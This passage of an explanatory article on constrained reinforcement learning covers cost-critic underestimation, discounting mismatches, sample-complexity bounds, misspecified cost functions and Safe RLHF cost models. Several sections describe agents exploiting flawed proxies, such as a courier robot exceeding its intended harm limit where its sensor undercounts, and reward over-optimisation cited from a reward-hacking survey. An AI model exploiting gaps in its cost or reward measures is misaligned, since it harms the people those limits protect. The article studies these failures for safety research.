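$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\min_a\bigl(Q_c(s,a)+\epsilon_a\bigr)\Bigr]\;\le\;\min_a Q_c(s,a).$$

For example, suppose two actions both have a true future cost of 20, and each prediction is independently 4 too high or 4 too low, with equal probability. The lower of the two predictions is 16 three-quarters of the time and 24 otherwise, so it averages 18. With ten such actions, the lowest prediction would average almost exactly 16. The true cost is still 20 whichever action the agent takes. The same problem arose when choosing among ten policies, but here it occurs in every state.

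As Wu and colleagues note, the agent tries to lower predicted cost only when the multiplier $\lambda$ is above zero. A binding constraint requires a positive multiplier, so the agent tends to underestimate cost in the problems where it has no unused budget to absorb the error. Reinforcement learning researchers have long known about the corresponding bias in ordinary training, where an agent that maximises noisy predictions overestimates its reward.

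Most deep agents don't take an exact minimum over actions. They adjust a policy network in small steps, and Gao and colleagues adapt an argument for this case from TD3. Start from the current policy and take a small step to reduce cost. Let $\pi$ be the result if the agent uses the true cost values $Q_c$, and $\hat\pi$ the result if it uses the critic $\hat Q_c$. Averaged over states,

$$\hat Q_c(\hat\pi)\;\le\;\hat Q_c(\pi)\;\le\;Q_c(\pi)\;\le\;Q_c(\hat\pi).$$

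The first inequality holds because $\hat\pi$ comes from a step that reduces the critic's prediction as fast as possible. The last holds because $\pi$ comes from a step that does the same for the true cost. The middle one is the assumption that the critic doesn't overestimate the cost of $\pi$ on average. An unbiased critic satisfies it with equality. So even a critic that was right on average before the step underestimates the cost of the policy it helped to produce. The argument doesn't cover a critic that overestimates the cost before the step.

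Small errors can then accumulate. An agent rarely waits until the end of an episode to train its critic. It moves the prediction towards a target, the cost of the current step plus the discounted prediction for the next state and action:

$$c(s,a)+\gamma\,\hat Q_c(s',a').$$

This is called bootstrapping, because the critic learns from its own predictions. If the next prediction is too low, so is the target. Suppose that every step adds a new underestimate of $b$. The total underestimate $e$ then satisfies $e=b+\gamma e$, which gives

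$$e=\frac{b}{1-\gamma}.$$

With a per-step error of $b=0.05$ and $\gamma=0.99$, the total discounted error is 5, which is a fifth of a discounted budget of 25. Over only 100 steps, it reaches about 3.2.

Accuracy matters more for the cost estimate than for the reward estimate. Wu and colleagues point out that a reward critic can be far from the true values and still be useful if it ranks the actions correctly. For example, adding 5 to every reward prediction changes no decision. But the dual update compares the cost estimate with a fixed budget. If the budget is 25 and the estimate is 5 too low for every policy, a courier robot with a true cost of 27 appears to cost 22. The multiplier then falls when it should rise, and the robot settles at a true cost of 30.

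### How far off are trained critics?

Wu and colleagues tested SAC-Lagrangian on two control tasks. This algorithm is off-policy, which means it reuses experience from earlier versions of the policy. The current policy visits states and takes actions in different proportions from those in the stored data, which makes the critic's errors larger. At intervals during training, they ran the current policy for 100 episodes, averaged the discounted costs, and compared the result with the critic's predictions. The critic severely underestimated the cost, and the agents satisfied the constraint poorly.

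They then changed the cost estimate to see whether the violations would fall. Their method, called CAL, trains four to six critics on the same data with different starting weights, and uses

$$\text{mean prediction}+k\times\text{standard deviation of the predictions}.$$

The critics disagree most where data is scarce, so the cost estimate rises most there. With $k=0$, which leaves only the mean, violations increased significantly, and on two button-pressing tasks the agent never found a policy that satisfied the constraint. Larger values of $k$ generally lowered the cost, but very large ones also limited the reward.

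This result is weaker evidence about the cause than it looks, because raising the cost estimate makes an agent more cautious even if the original estimate was accurate, just as lowering the limit would. The comparison with real episodes is the direct evidence that the critic was wrong. Another experiment also supports this. When Wu and colleagues let the competing algorithms make more training updates for each step of experience, rewards improved but constraint satisfaction didn't, so extra training on the same kind of data evidently did not remove whatever was causing the violations.

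Gao and colleagues checked whether the problem also affects CPO and the PID-controlled multiplier, which are on-policy and so learn only from episodes the current policy has just produced. In both algorithms, the critics consistently and significantly underestimated cost across several environments, so stale data can't be the whole explanation. Gao and colleagues estimated each true value from 1,000 episodes. If the discounted cost varies between episodes by about as much as its mean, that average has a standard error of about 3% of the mean, compared with about 10% for 100 episodes. Both teams present the bias as curves over training, so the evidence shows its direction much more clearly than its size.

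In Gao and colleagues' formulation, CPO and the PID method both start from the current policy's cost, which the agent can measure by averaging its latest episodes, and use the critic only to predict the change. The critic's error therefore doesn't translate directly into a violation of the same size. If the PID agent's measured cost is above the limit, its multiplier keeps rising whatever the critic predicts. An underestimate can delay the agent's return to the limit and cause violations during training, without keeping its cost above the limit permanently. In an off-policy method that also sets the multiplier from the critic's predictions, as CAL does, nothing corrects an error in the predicted cost level.

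For on-policy methods, how the errors differ between states matters more than their average. If the critic is 5 too low in every state, the comparison between actions is unaffected. But suppose the true future cost is 30 next to a crowd and 10 in an empty street. If the critic predicts 20 and 10, walking up to the crowd appears to add 10 units of cost when it really adds 20. The penalty is then half of what it should be, and the agent goes there too often.

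Gao and colleagues' correction, MICE, targets errors of this kind. It stores unsafe states that the agent has visited and adds an extra cost to states that resemble them. It compares the critic's predictions with the costs of sampled episodes, and reduces the extra cost when the predictions become too high. With MICE, the bias moved close to zero and violations fell. When Gao and colleagues replaced the extra cost with a constant of 3, 5 or 15, reward fell, and a constant of 5 led to more violations than a constant of 3. This is what one would expect if the harm comes from underestimates in particular states, because a constant doesn't distinguish dangerous states from safe ones.

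They also tried a simpler correction borrowed from TD3, in which the agent trains two cost critics and uses the higher prediction. On two navigation tasks this reduced the underestimate but did not remove it. Gao and colleagues attribute the remainder to how slowly neural networks change, which keeps the two critics' errors correlated, so taking the higher prediction corrects little. Minimising over noise may also be only part of the cause. An on-policy critic evaluates the policy that produced its data, with no explicit minimum in its target, so the textbook argument fits CPO less closely than SAC-Lagrangian. If an agent has just learned a faster and riskier behaviour, for example, a critic that adapts slowly would also predict too little cost.

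An agent that learns only from a fixed dataset can't measure its own policy's cost. *Reward-Safety Balance in Offline Safe RL via Diffusion Regularization* (Guo, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) studies this setting, using a deliberately pessimistic cost critic. For a simplified version of the method, with finitely many states and actions, the paper bounds the expected violation by the sum of a term that shrinks with more training iterations and a term proportional to the error in evaluating policies from the dataset, which further training doesn't reduce. Once the optimisation has converged, only the estimation error remains, so the bound has the same form as the violation identity.

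### Discounted critics and undiscounted limits

A critic can predict the right number and still mislead the agent if the limit refers to a different total. Critics usually predict discounted cost, while benchmark limits often apply to the plain sum over an episode. Suppose an episode has 1,000 steps, the discount factor is 0.99 and a policy is unsafe in 2.5% of its steps, spread evenly. Its undiscounted cost is 25. An accurate critic predicts, at the start of the episode,

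$$0.025\times\frac{1-0.99^{1000}}{1-0.99}\approx 2.5.$$

If the training code compares this prediction with a limit of 25, the policy appears to have used a tenth of its budget. The agent can then increase its unsafe steps until the prediction reaches 25. At that point it is unsafe in 250 steps of every episode, ten times the intended limit, although the critic has made no error.

Dividing the limit by ten fixes this example only because the costs are spread evenly. A cost 500 steps into the episode has a weight of $0.99^{500}$, or about 0.007. A policy that is safe for the first half of each episode and unsafe at every step of the second half has an undiscounted cost of 500, but its discounted cost from the start is about 0.65, well under the converted limit of 2.5.

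Averaging the predictions over states from the whole episode, as Wu and colleagues do in their constraint, rather than only over starting states, removes most of this dependence on timing. For long episodes, that average is roughly the undiscounted cost divided by ten, whether the unsafe steps come in the middle or at the end, so the limit still has to be scaled by the same factor. Costs in the first hundred steps or so still count for less, because few earlier states have predictions that include them.

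Gao and colleagues limit the discounted cost to 25, with a discount factor of 0.99 and episodes of up to 1,000 steps. If costs are spread evenly, this limit is about ten times looser than a limit of 25 on the undiscounted sum. Discounting doesn't explain the bias that Gao's and Wu's teams measured, because both teams compared discounted predictions with discounted costs from real episodes. An agent could have both a looser limit and a biased cost estimate, and the two errors would compound.

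### How much more data does strict safety need?

Aiming below the limit prevents violations caused by estimation error. If the courier robot knows every policy's cost to within $m$ units, it can set its working limit to $25-m$, and any policy it chooses will have a true cost of at most 25. In the worst case the estimate is $m$ too high, so the true cost is only $25-2m$, and at a shadow price of 0.2 the robot gives up $0.4m$ of reward. With $m=2$ the loss is up to 0.8. To keep the loss to 0.1, the robot needs $m=0.25$, so its estimates must be eight times more accurate. Statistical errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so this takes about 64 times as much data.

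The shadow price therefore determines how much data a safety guarantee needs. If each unit of cost were worth 2 in reward instead of 0.2, the same loss of 0.1 would require $m=0.025$ and another hundredfold increase in data.

This calculation is central to the results in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, by Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári. The agent has a simulator that can sample the next state for any state and action. It collects the same number of samples for every state-action pair, estimates the transition probabilities, and solves the resulting constrained problem. The paper bounds the number of samples the agent needs to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best permitted reward under two standards of safety. Relaxed feasibility allows the policy to exceed the cost limit by up to $\varepsilon$, while strict feasibility allows no violation.

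The algorithm is the same for both, apart from its settings. For relaxed feasibility, it loosens the limit slightly, so that an estimation error doesn't exclude the best policy. For strict feasibility, it tightens the limit by a margin $\Delta$ to absorb the error. Let $\zeta$ be the slack of the safest policy, $S$ the number of states and $A$ the number of actions. Rewards and costs are between 0 and 1 per step. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the number of samples is

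$$\text{relaxed: }\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2},\qquad \text{strict: }\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^5\zeta^2\varepsilon^2}.$$

The relaxed bound matches the known requirement for unconstrained problems, so by this measure, learning to satisfy a limit approximately is no harder than learning to maximise reward.

A margin of $\Delta$ lowers the reward by about $\lambda^*\Delta$, and by the earlier bound from Slater's condition, the multiplier $\lambda^*$ is at most about $1/((1-\gamma)\zeta)$. To lose no more than $\varepsilon$ in reward, the agent must therefore keep $\Delta$ to about $\varepsilon(1-\gamma)\zeta$. The margin guarantees strict feasibility only if the error in the cost estimate is no larger than $\Delta$. Substituting this smaller error for $\varepsilon$ in the relaxed bound gives the bound for strict feasibility, including its extra factor.

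Strict feasibility multiplies the data requirement by $1/((1-\gamma)\zeta)^2$, where $(1-\gamma)\zeta$ is the safest policy's slack as a fraction of the largest possible total cost. At $\gamma=0.99$ the largest total is 100. Strict feasibility then takes about 4 times as much data if the safest policy has a slack of 50, about 100 times as much if the slack is 10, and about 10,000 times as much if it is 1.

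Vaswani and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can do substantially better in the worst case. They construct a family of problems that differ only in one transition probability, and show that an agent needs that many samples to tell them apart. If it can't, it must either risk a violation in one problem or give up too much reward in another. A particular task with a low shadow price may need far fewer samples. These results assume that the agent knows the cost function exactly, so an error in the cost function would be an additional source of error.

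The same gap between relaxed and strict feasibility appears when an agent maximises its long-run average reward. In *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs*, Wei, Li and Yang (2025) find that the number of samples needed is proportional to $1/\varepsilon^2$ for relaxed feasibility and to $1/(\varepsilon^2\zeta^2)$ for strict feasibility, and they prove a matching lower bound for the strict case. The slack $\zeta$ is now a cost per step, so the discount factor no longer appears. If the safest policy stays 0.1 per step under the limit, strict feasibility again takes about 100 times as many samples.

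An agent that learns in the real environment, rather than in a simulator where mistakes are harmless, can avoid violations only if it already knows something safe to do. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, assume that the agent starts with one strictly feasible policy and knows its cost, $c_0$. Their algorithm adds an uncertainty bonus to every cost estimate, so that the estimate exceeds the true cost with high probability, and considers only policies whose inflated estimates are within the limit. The bonus for a state and action shrinks as the agent visits them more often. The agent uses only the safe policy until the inflated estimate of that policy's cost falls below the midpoint between $c_0$ and the limit.

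The courier robot's safe policy is to take the slow route, which has a cost of 10, so the midpoint between that cost and the budget of 25 is 17.5. Suppose the inflated estimates are 15 for the slow route and 100 for the fast one. The robot can then take the fast route with probability $10/85$, about one day in nine, at a true cost of 13.5. Each fast trip improves the estimate for the fast route. As the inflated estimates approach 10 and 40, the probability of taking the fast route rises towards one half, and the true cost approaches 25 from below.

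With high probability, every policy the algorithm uses over $K$ episodes satisfies the limit. The total reward lost compared with the optimal policy grows like $\sqrt K$, so the average loss per episode shrinks to zero. The leading term of the bound on the total loss contains the factor $1/(d-c_0)$, where $d-c_0$ is the slack of the known safe policy. If the only known safe policy had a cost of 24 instead of 10, the slack would be 1 instead of 15 and the leading term would be 15 times larger.

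Earlier algorithms with similar reward guarantees used optimistic estimates of uncertain quantities to encourage exploration, and allowed a total violation that also grows like $\sqrt K$. In that total, a policy under budget in one episode can offset one over budget in another. The courier robot that alternates between routes under the dual update would have almost no violation by this measure, even though half of its policies are infeasible. The pessimistic algorithm's guarantee applies to each policy separately.

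If the agent knows that a strictly feasible policy with cost $c_0$ exists, but not the policy itself, a second algorithm tightens the limit by a margin that starts large and shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt k$, where $k$ is the episode number. The algorithm may violate the original limit while it searches, but with high probability its total violation stays below a bound that doesn't depend on the number of episodes.

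## What happens when the cost function itself is learned or wrong?

Algorithms that keep every policy within the limit allow for uncertainty about rarely tried actions, but they assume that each observed cost is correct. The cost function, which a designer writes or a model learns from human judgements, may omit some of the harm. The agent can then know its measured cost exactly and still exceed the limit the designer intended.

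Comparing a cost critic's predictions with the costs recorded in new episodes reveals errors in the critic but not in the cost function, because the recorded costs contain the cost function's errors. At the optimum, the measured cost is exactly $d$ even if the cost function is wrong, and collecting more data doesn't change this.

### A cost function that leaves out part of the harm

Suppose the courier robot's distance sensor fails to register one second in five of close contact with pedestrians, on both routes. The measured cost of going fast with probability $p$ is then $0.8\,(10+30p)$. This measured cost reaches the limit of 25 when the true cost is $25/0.8=31.25$, so the robot goes fast on 71% of days and exceeds the limit by 6.25. More generally, if a cost function leaves out a share $m$ of all harm, the true cost can rise to $d/(1-m)$ under a limit of $d$.

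After another million deliveries, the average recorded cost would still be 25. A small amount of independent data is much more useful. An auditor who watched 20 deliveries on camera would count about 625 seconds of close contact, about 125 of them missing from the robot's record.

An error concentrated in one place can cause a larger violation than an error spread evenly. Suppose the sensor works on the slow route but registers only half of the close contact in the market. The fast route then has a measured cost of 20 instead of 40, which is under the limit of 25, so the robot takes it every day. The measured slack is 5 and the multiplier is 0. By the same identity as for estimation errors, the true violation is the missing cost minus the measured slack, $20-5=15$.

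All the usual checks for a slack constraint give the wrong answer here, so apparent slack doesn't prove that the robot is safe. An agent trained without the limit also has a measured cost of 20, and raising the limit to 30 changes neither the robot's cost nor its reward, so the limit looks generous. A safety margin helps only if it is larger than the apparent slack. If the designer lowers the limit from 25 to 20, the robot still goes fast every day. At a limit of 19, it goes fast nine days in ten and has a true cost of 37. To bring the true cost down to 25, the designer would have to limit the measured cost to 15.

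Testing the sensor before training may not reveal the size of the problem either. Suppose the market has two aisles, each with a reward of 10 and a true cost of 40. The sensor works perfectly in one aisle and misses two of every five seconds in the other. A designer who tests it equally in both aisles finds that it misses one second in five overall. But the measured cost of the second aisle is 24, so the trained robot uses that aisle every day and exceeds the budget by 15.

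| What the cost function leaves out | Days on the fast route | Measured cost | $\lambda^*$ | True cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 25 | 0.2 | 25 |
| One second in five, on both routes | 71% | 25 | 0.25 | 31.25 |
| Two seconds in five, in one market aisle | 100% | 24 | 0 | 40 |
| Half of the fast route's cost | 100% | 20 | 0 | 40 |

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the same effect for learned rewards and calls it "optimization amplification". With strong enough optimisation, the policy moves to behaviour for which the proxy is no longer reliable, and small imperfections in the proxy lead to systematic exploitation.

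### Costs from written rules

Writing a cost function by hand takes expertise, and whether an agent has broken a rule such as "after stepping through water, don't touch lava" depends on its whole history. In *From Text to Trajectory*, Dong, Zhu and colleagues (2024) built TTCT, a model that turns written rules into costs. It encodes the rule and the agent's history as vectors and measures how similar they are. If the similarity passes a threshold, the current step gets a cost of 1. Otherwise it gets a cost between 0 and 1, which is meant to be higher when the step brings a violation closer.

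In a test on stored examples, TTCT caught 98% of real violations, and 81% of the violations it flagged were real. At those rates it would count about 122 violations for every 100 real ones, so an agent that spent its whole measured budget would be somewhat under the true limit. However, Dong and colleagues collected the examples from an agent acting at random. A trained agent pursues reward and may behave in ways a random one rarely does, so TTCT's error rates could be quite different for the trained agent.

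They then trained agents in two settings, a grid with lava, water and grass, and the Safety-Gymnasium goal task. Each episode used one of more than 200 written rules, drawn at random, and ended if the agent broke the rule. The average cost is therefore the share of episodes with a violation. As comparisons, they trained the same three algorithms with hand-written checks that charge a cost of 1 at the moment of violation, and with a version of TTCT that leaves out the costs for earlier steps. One of the algorithms, FOCOPS, first computes an ideal new policy and then fits the network to it.

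| Task and algorithm | Hand-written cost | TTCT | TTCT without early costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, PPO-Lagrangian | 0.61 | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| Grid, PID control | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.52 |
| Grid, FOCOPS | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Robot, PPO-Lagrangian | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.35 |
| Robot, PID control | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.29 |
| Robot, FOCOPS | 0.41 | 0.10 | 0.23 |

Agents trained with TTCT had fewer violations than agents trained with hand-written costs in all six comparisons, with similar or higher rewards. Most of the improvement evidently came from assigning costs to risky steps before a violation occurred, so it does not show that the learned cost was more accurate. The average violation rate was 0.24 with the full method, 0.40 without these early costs, and 0.44 with hand-written costs. Early costs help the agent learn sooner what to avoid, and they also raise its measured cost.

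The violation rates may also be unreliable. Dong and colleagues write that TTCT predicts all the costs when they train with it, which leaves it unclear whether TTCT or the hand-written checks scored the trained agents. If TTCT scored them, the results also omit any violation it failed to detect.

### Learned costs for language models

Nobody can write a formula for a harmful answer, so developers of language models usually learn one from human judgements. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model is trained to score highly on the reward model. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) had crowdworkers rank answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and label each answer safe or unsafe using 14 categories of harm. They used the helpfulness rankings to train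 a reward model and the harmlessness data to train a cost model, whose output should be positive for harmful answers and negative for harmless ones.

Dai and colleagues first state the constraint that they actually want, which is a cost of at most 0 for every answer to every prompt. Because reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee this, they replace it with a limit on the average cost:

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}\,[R(x,y)]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\,[C(x,y)]\le d,$$

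where $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is the language model's answer, $R$ is the reward model and $C$ is the cost model. They trained in three rounds, with $d$ equal to 0 in the first and −3 in the other two.

The cost model is trained so that $1/(1+e^{-C})$ is roughly the probability that an answer with cost $C$ is harmful. An answer with a cost of 0 is as likely to be harmful as not, while one with a cost of −3 has about a 5% chance. A limit of 0 on the average cost was therefore quite permissive.

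The method raises or lowers $\lambda$ using a moving average of the cost model's scores. If the cost model scores harmful answers as safe, the measured cost falls and so does $\lambda$. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which extends the method to models that also take images, uses the same rule.

On test data, the three cost models classified 95.6%, 84.5% and 85.9% of answers correctly as safe or unsafe. Accuracy fell after the first round, when the researchers began adding prompts from red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to provoke harmful answers. The later two models were wrong about one answer in seven and could miss many harmful answers, but the figures don't show how many errors were harmful answers scored as safe, the only kind that leads to violations. The human judgments are uncertain too, since crowdworkers agreed with one another on safety only 67% of the time.

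Human judgements of the finished models are nevertheless encouraging. Crowdworkers labelled 53.1% of the starting model's answers to the evaluation prompts harmful, and 2.45% after the third round. In pairwise comparisons, both people and GPT-4 preferred the final model to the starting one for harmlessness and for helpfulness. Dai and colleagues plot the measured costs of individual answers but give no final average to compare with the limit of −3. They do report that in the third round, once the model was safe enough, training mostly maintained harmlessness while moving the answers towards higher reward, as one would expect of an agent near its limit.

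Repeated labelling probably helped a lot to keep the rate of harmful answers low. Before the second and third rounds, researchers attacked the latest model and collected the prompts that worked. The first model, for instance, refused to name an ideal murder weapon but described some in its refusal. People labelled answers to such prompts, and the next cost model was trained on those labels, which added information that more scores from the old cost model could not have provided. The evaluation could still have missed blind spots that the labellers shared, because the crowdworkers who judged the final answers used the same 14 categories. It also covered only single exchanges, not longer conversations.

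### When very safe answers pay for harmful ones

In the robot benchmarks, a cost can't be negative, so a limit on the average cost bounds how often very costly episodes occur. Safe RLHF has no such bound, because a harmless answer has a negative cost. Suppose two thirds of a model's answers score −5 and the other third score 1. The average is −3, so the model meets the limit, although the cost model classifies a third of the answers as harmful. If the harmless answers scored −8 instead of −5, the model could give an even larger share of harmful answers and still meet the limit.

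*Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) addresses this problem with rectified policy optimisation (RePO). A rectifier turns negative costs into zero, so a very safe answer cannot offset a harmful one. In the example, the average rectified cost is $1/3$, above a limit of 0. The policy can bring it down to 0 only by no longer giving answers that the cost model scores as harmful, which restores the per-answer constraint that Dai and colleagues started from.

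The experiments used two small language models, Alpaca-7B and Llama3.2-3B. RePO improved safety more than the methods with an average limit, as measured by both learned scoring models and GPT-4, and its learned helpfulness scores were no lower than those of the starting models. RePO differs from Safe RLHF mainly in the rectifier, so comparing the two gives reasonable evidence that the average limit was part of the problem. GPT-4 is also a more independent judge than a cost model, though it is still automated.

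*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes other successors. HC-RLHF (2025) replaces the limit on average cost with a high-confidence guarantee, and RAD (2026) constrains the whole distribution of costs. SafeDPO (2025) replaces the reinforcement learning step with supervised learning. The paper's own method leaves the language model unchanged and trades off reward against cost while the model generates text.

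Such changes make the limit stricter or easier to enforce, but they don't correct the cost model. If the cost model gives a harmful answer a score of −5, a rectifier turns that score into zero, so the answer isn't penalized. Similarly, a high-confidence guarantee about the cost model's scores can hold even when the rate of real harm is high.

### Limits that stop a proxy from going too far

A limit can also protect against a flawed reward. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, trained GPT-2, a small language model, to write the next line of a conversation, using two reward signals. METEOR measures how closely the words match a human reply, and the other signal measures whether the reply has the same intent, such as asking a question. When they trained on either signal alone, text quality first rose with the score and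 then fell. They call the score at which quality peaks the proxy point.

Their remedy is to use the proxy points, 0.23 for METEOR and 0.48 for intent, as thresholds. In the best version, the agent stays as close as possible to the original language model while each score exactly equals its threshold. The scores ended near their thresholds, and the text quality was higher than with a fixed weighting of the two signals. When each score only had to be at least its threshold, the intent score continued past its proxy point, and the final quality was slightly lower.

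Reaching the boundary is desirable here because the designers set the thresholds at the points where the proxies stop being useful. Finding those points required ten training runs and another measure of quality, an average of six automatic text statistics. Results got worse when they moved both thresholds 10% up or down. The six statistics are also proxies, which Moskovitz and colleagues chose because they fall when the rewards go too high, and no person judged the text. The experiment shows how a constraint can limit the harm from a known flaw, but it is not evidence about safety.

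*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) applies the method, as a baseline, to a reward model that is a language model. It repeats the search for the proxy point several times and keeps the most conservative value. This adds a safety margin but means stopping while the proxy is still useful.

### Does a constraint only move the problem?

Critics of constrained reinforcement learning object that it only moves the alignment problem, the problem of making an agent behave as its user intends. The designer no longer has to fit safety into the reward function but must write a cost function instead, and a mistake there can also make the agent unsafe. The courier robot with the faulty sensor is an example.

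Ray and colleagues accept that someone has to specify the cost, but reply that a cost function can be learned from human judgements with the same techniques used to learn a reward function. They also conjecture that constraints make safety requirements easier to learn and to transfer between tasks, and that agents will meet those requirements more robustly. Separating what to do from what to avoid gives the learner useful structure. For example, a cost for striking a person applies whatever a robot is building, while a reward for assembling one product is little help in learning to assemble another.

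Later experiments give some support to the first conjecture. Dai and colleagues found that crowdworkers agreed with one another more often when they judged helpfulness and safety separately (69% and 67%) than when they gave a single overall preference (62%). Dong and colleagues applied TTCT without retraining to a second grid world with the same goal but different hazards, and the violation rate was comparable to that of agents trained there with hand-written costs. The two worlds are fairly similar, so this is a modest test of transfer.

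The second conjecture, about robustness, is harder to support. An agent at its limit has no slack to absorb a mistake in the cost function, but a fixed penalty is vulnerable to the same mistake. With correct costs, the courier robot takes the slow route at any penalty weight above 0.2. If the sensor registers only half of the fast route's cost, the fast route scores $10-20w$ and the slow route $4-10w$, so the robot takes the fast one at any weight below 0.6. At a weight of 0.4, this error would make the robot switch from never using the market to using it every day.

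The critics are therefore right that a constrained policy still needs a correct cost function, but so does a policy trained without a constraint. In practice, a limit is easier to audit than a penalty weight. An auditor can use a camera and a stopwatch to check whether close contact stays within 25 seconds per delivery, but a penalty weight of 0.4 doesn't specify an amount of contact to check.
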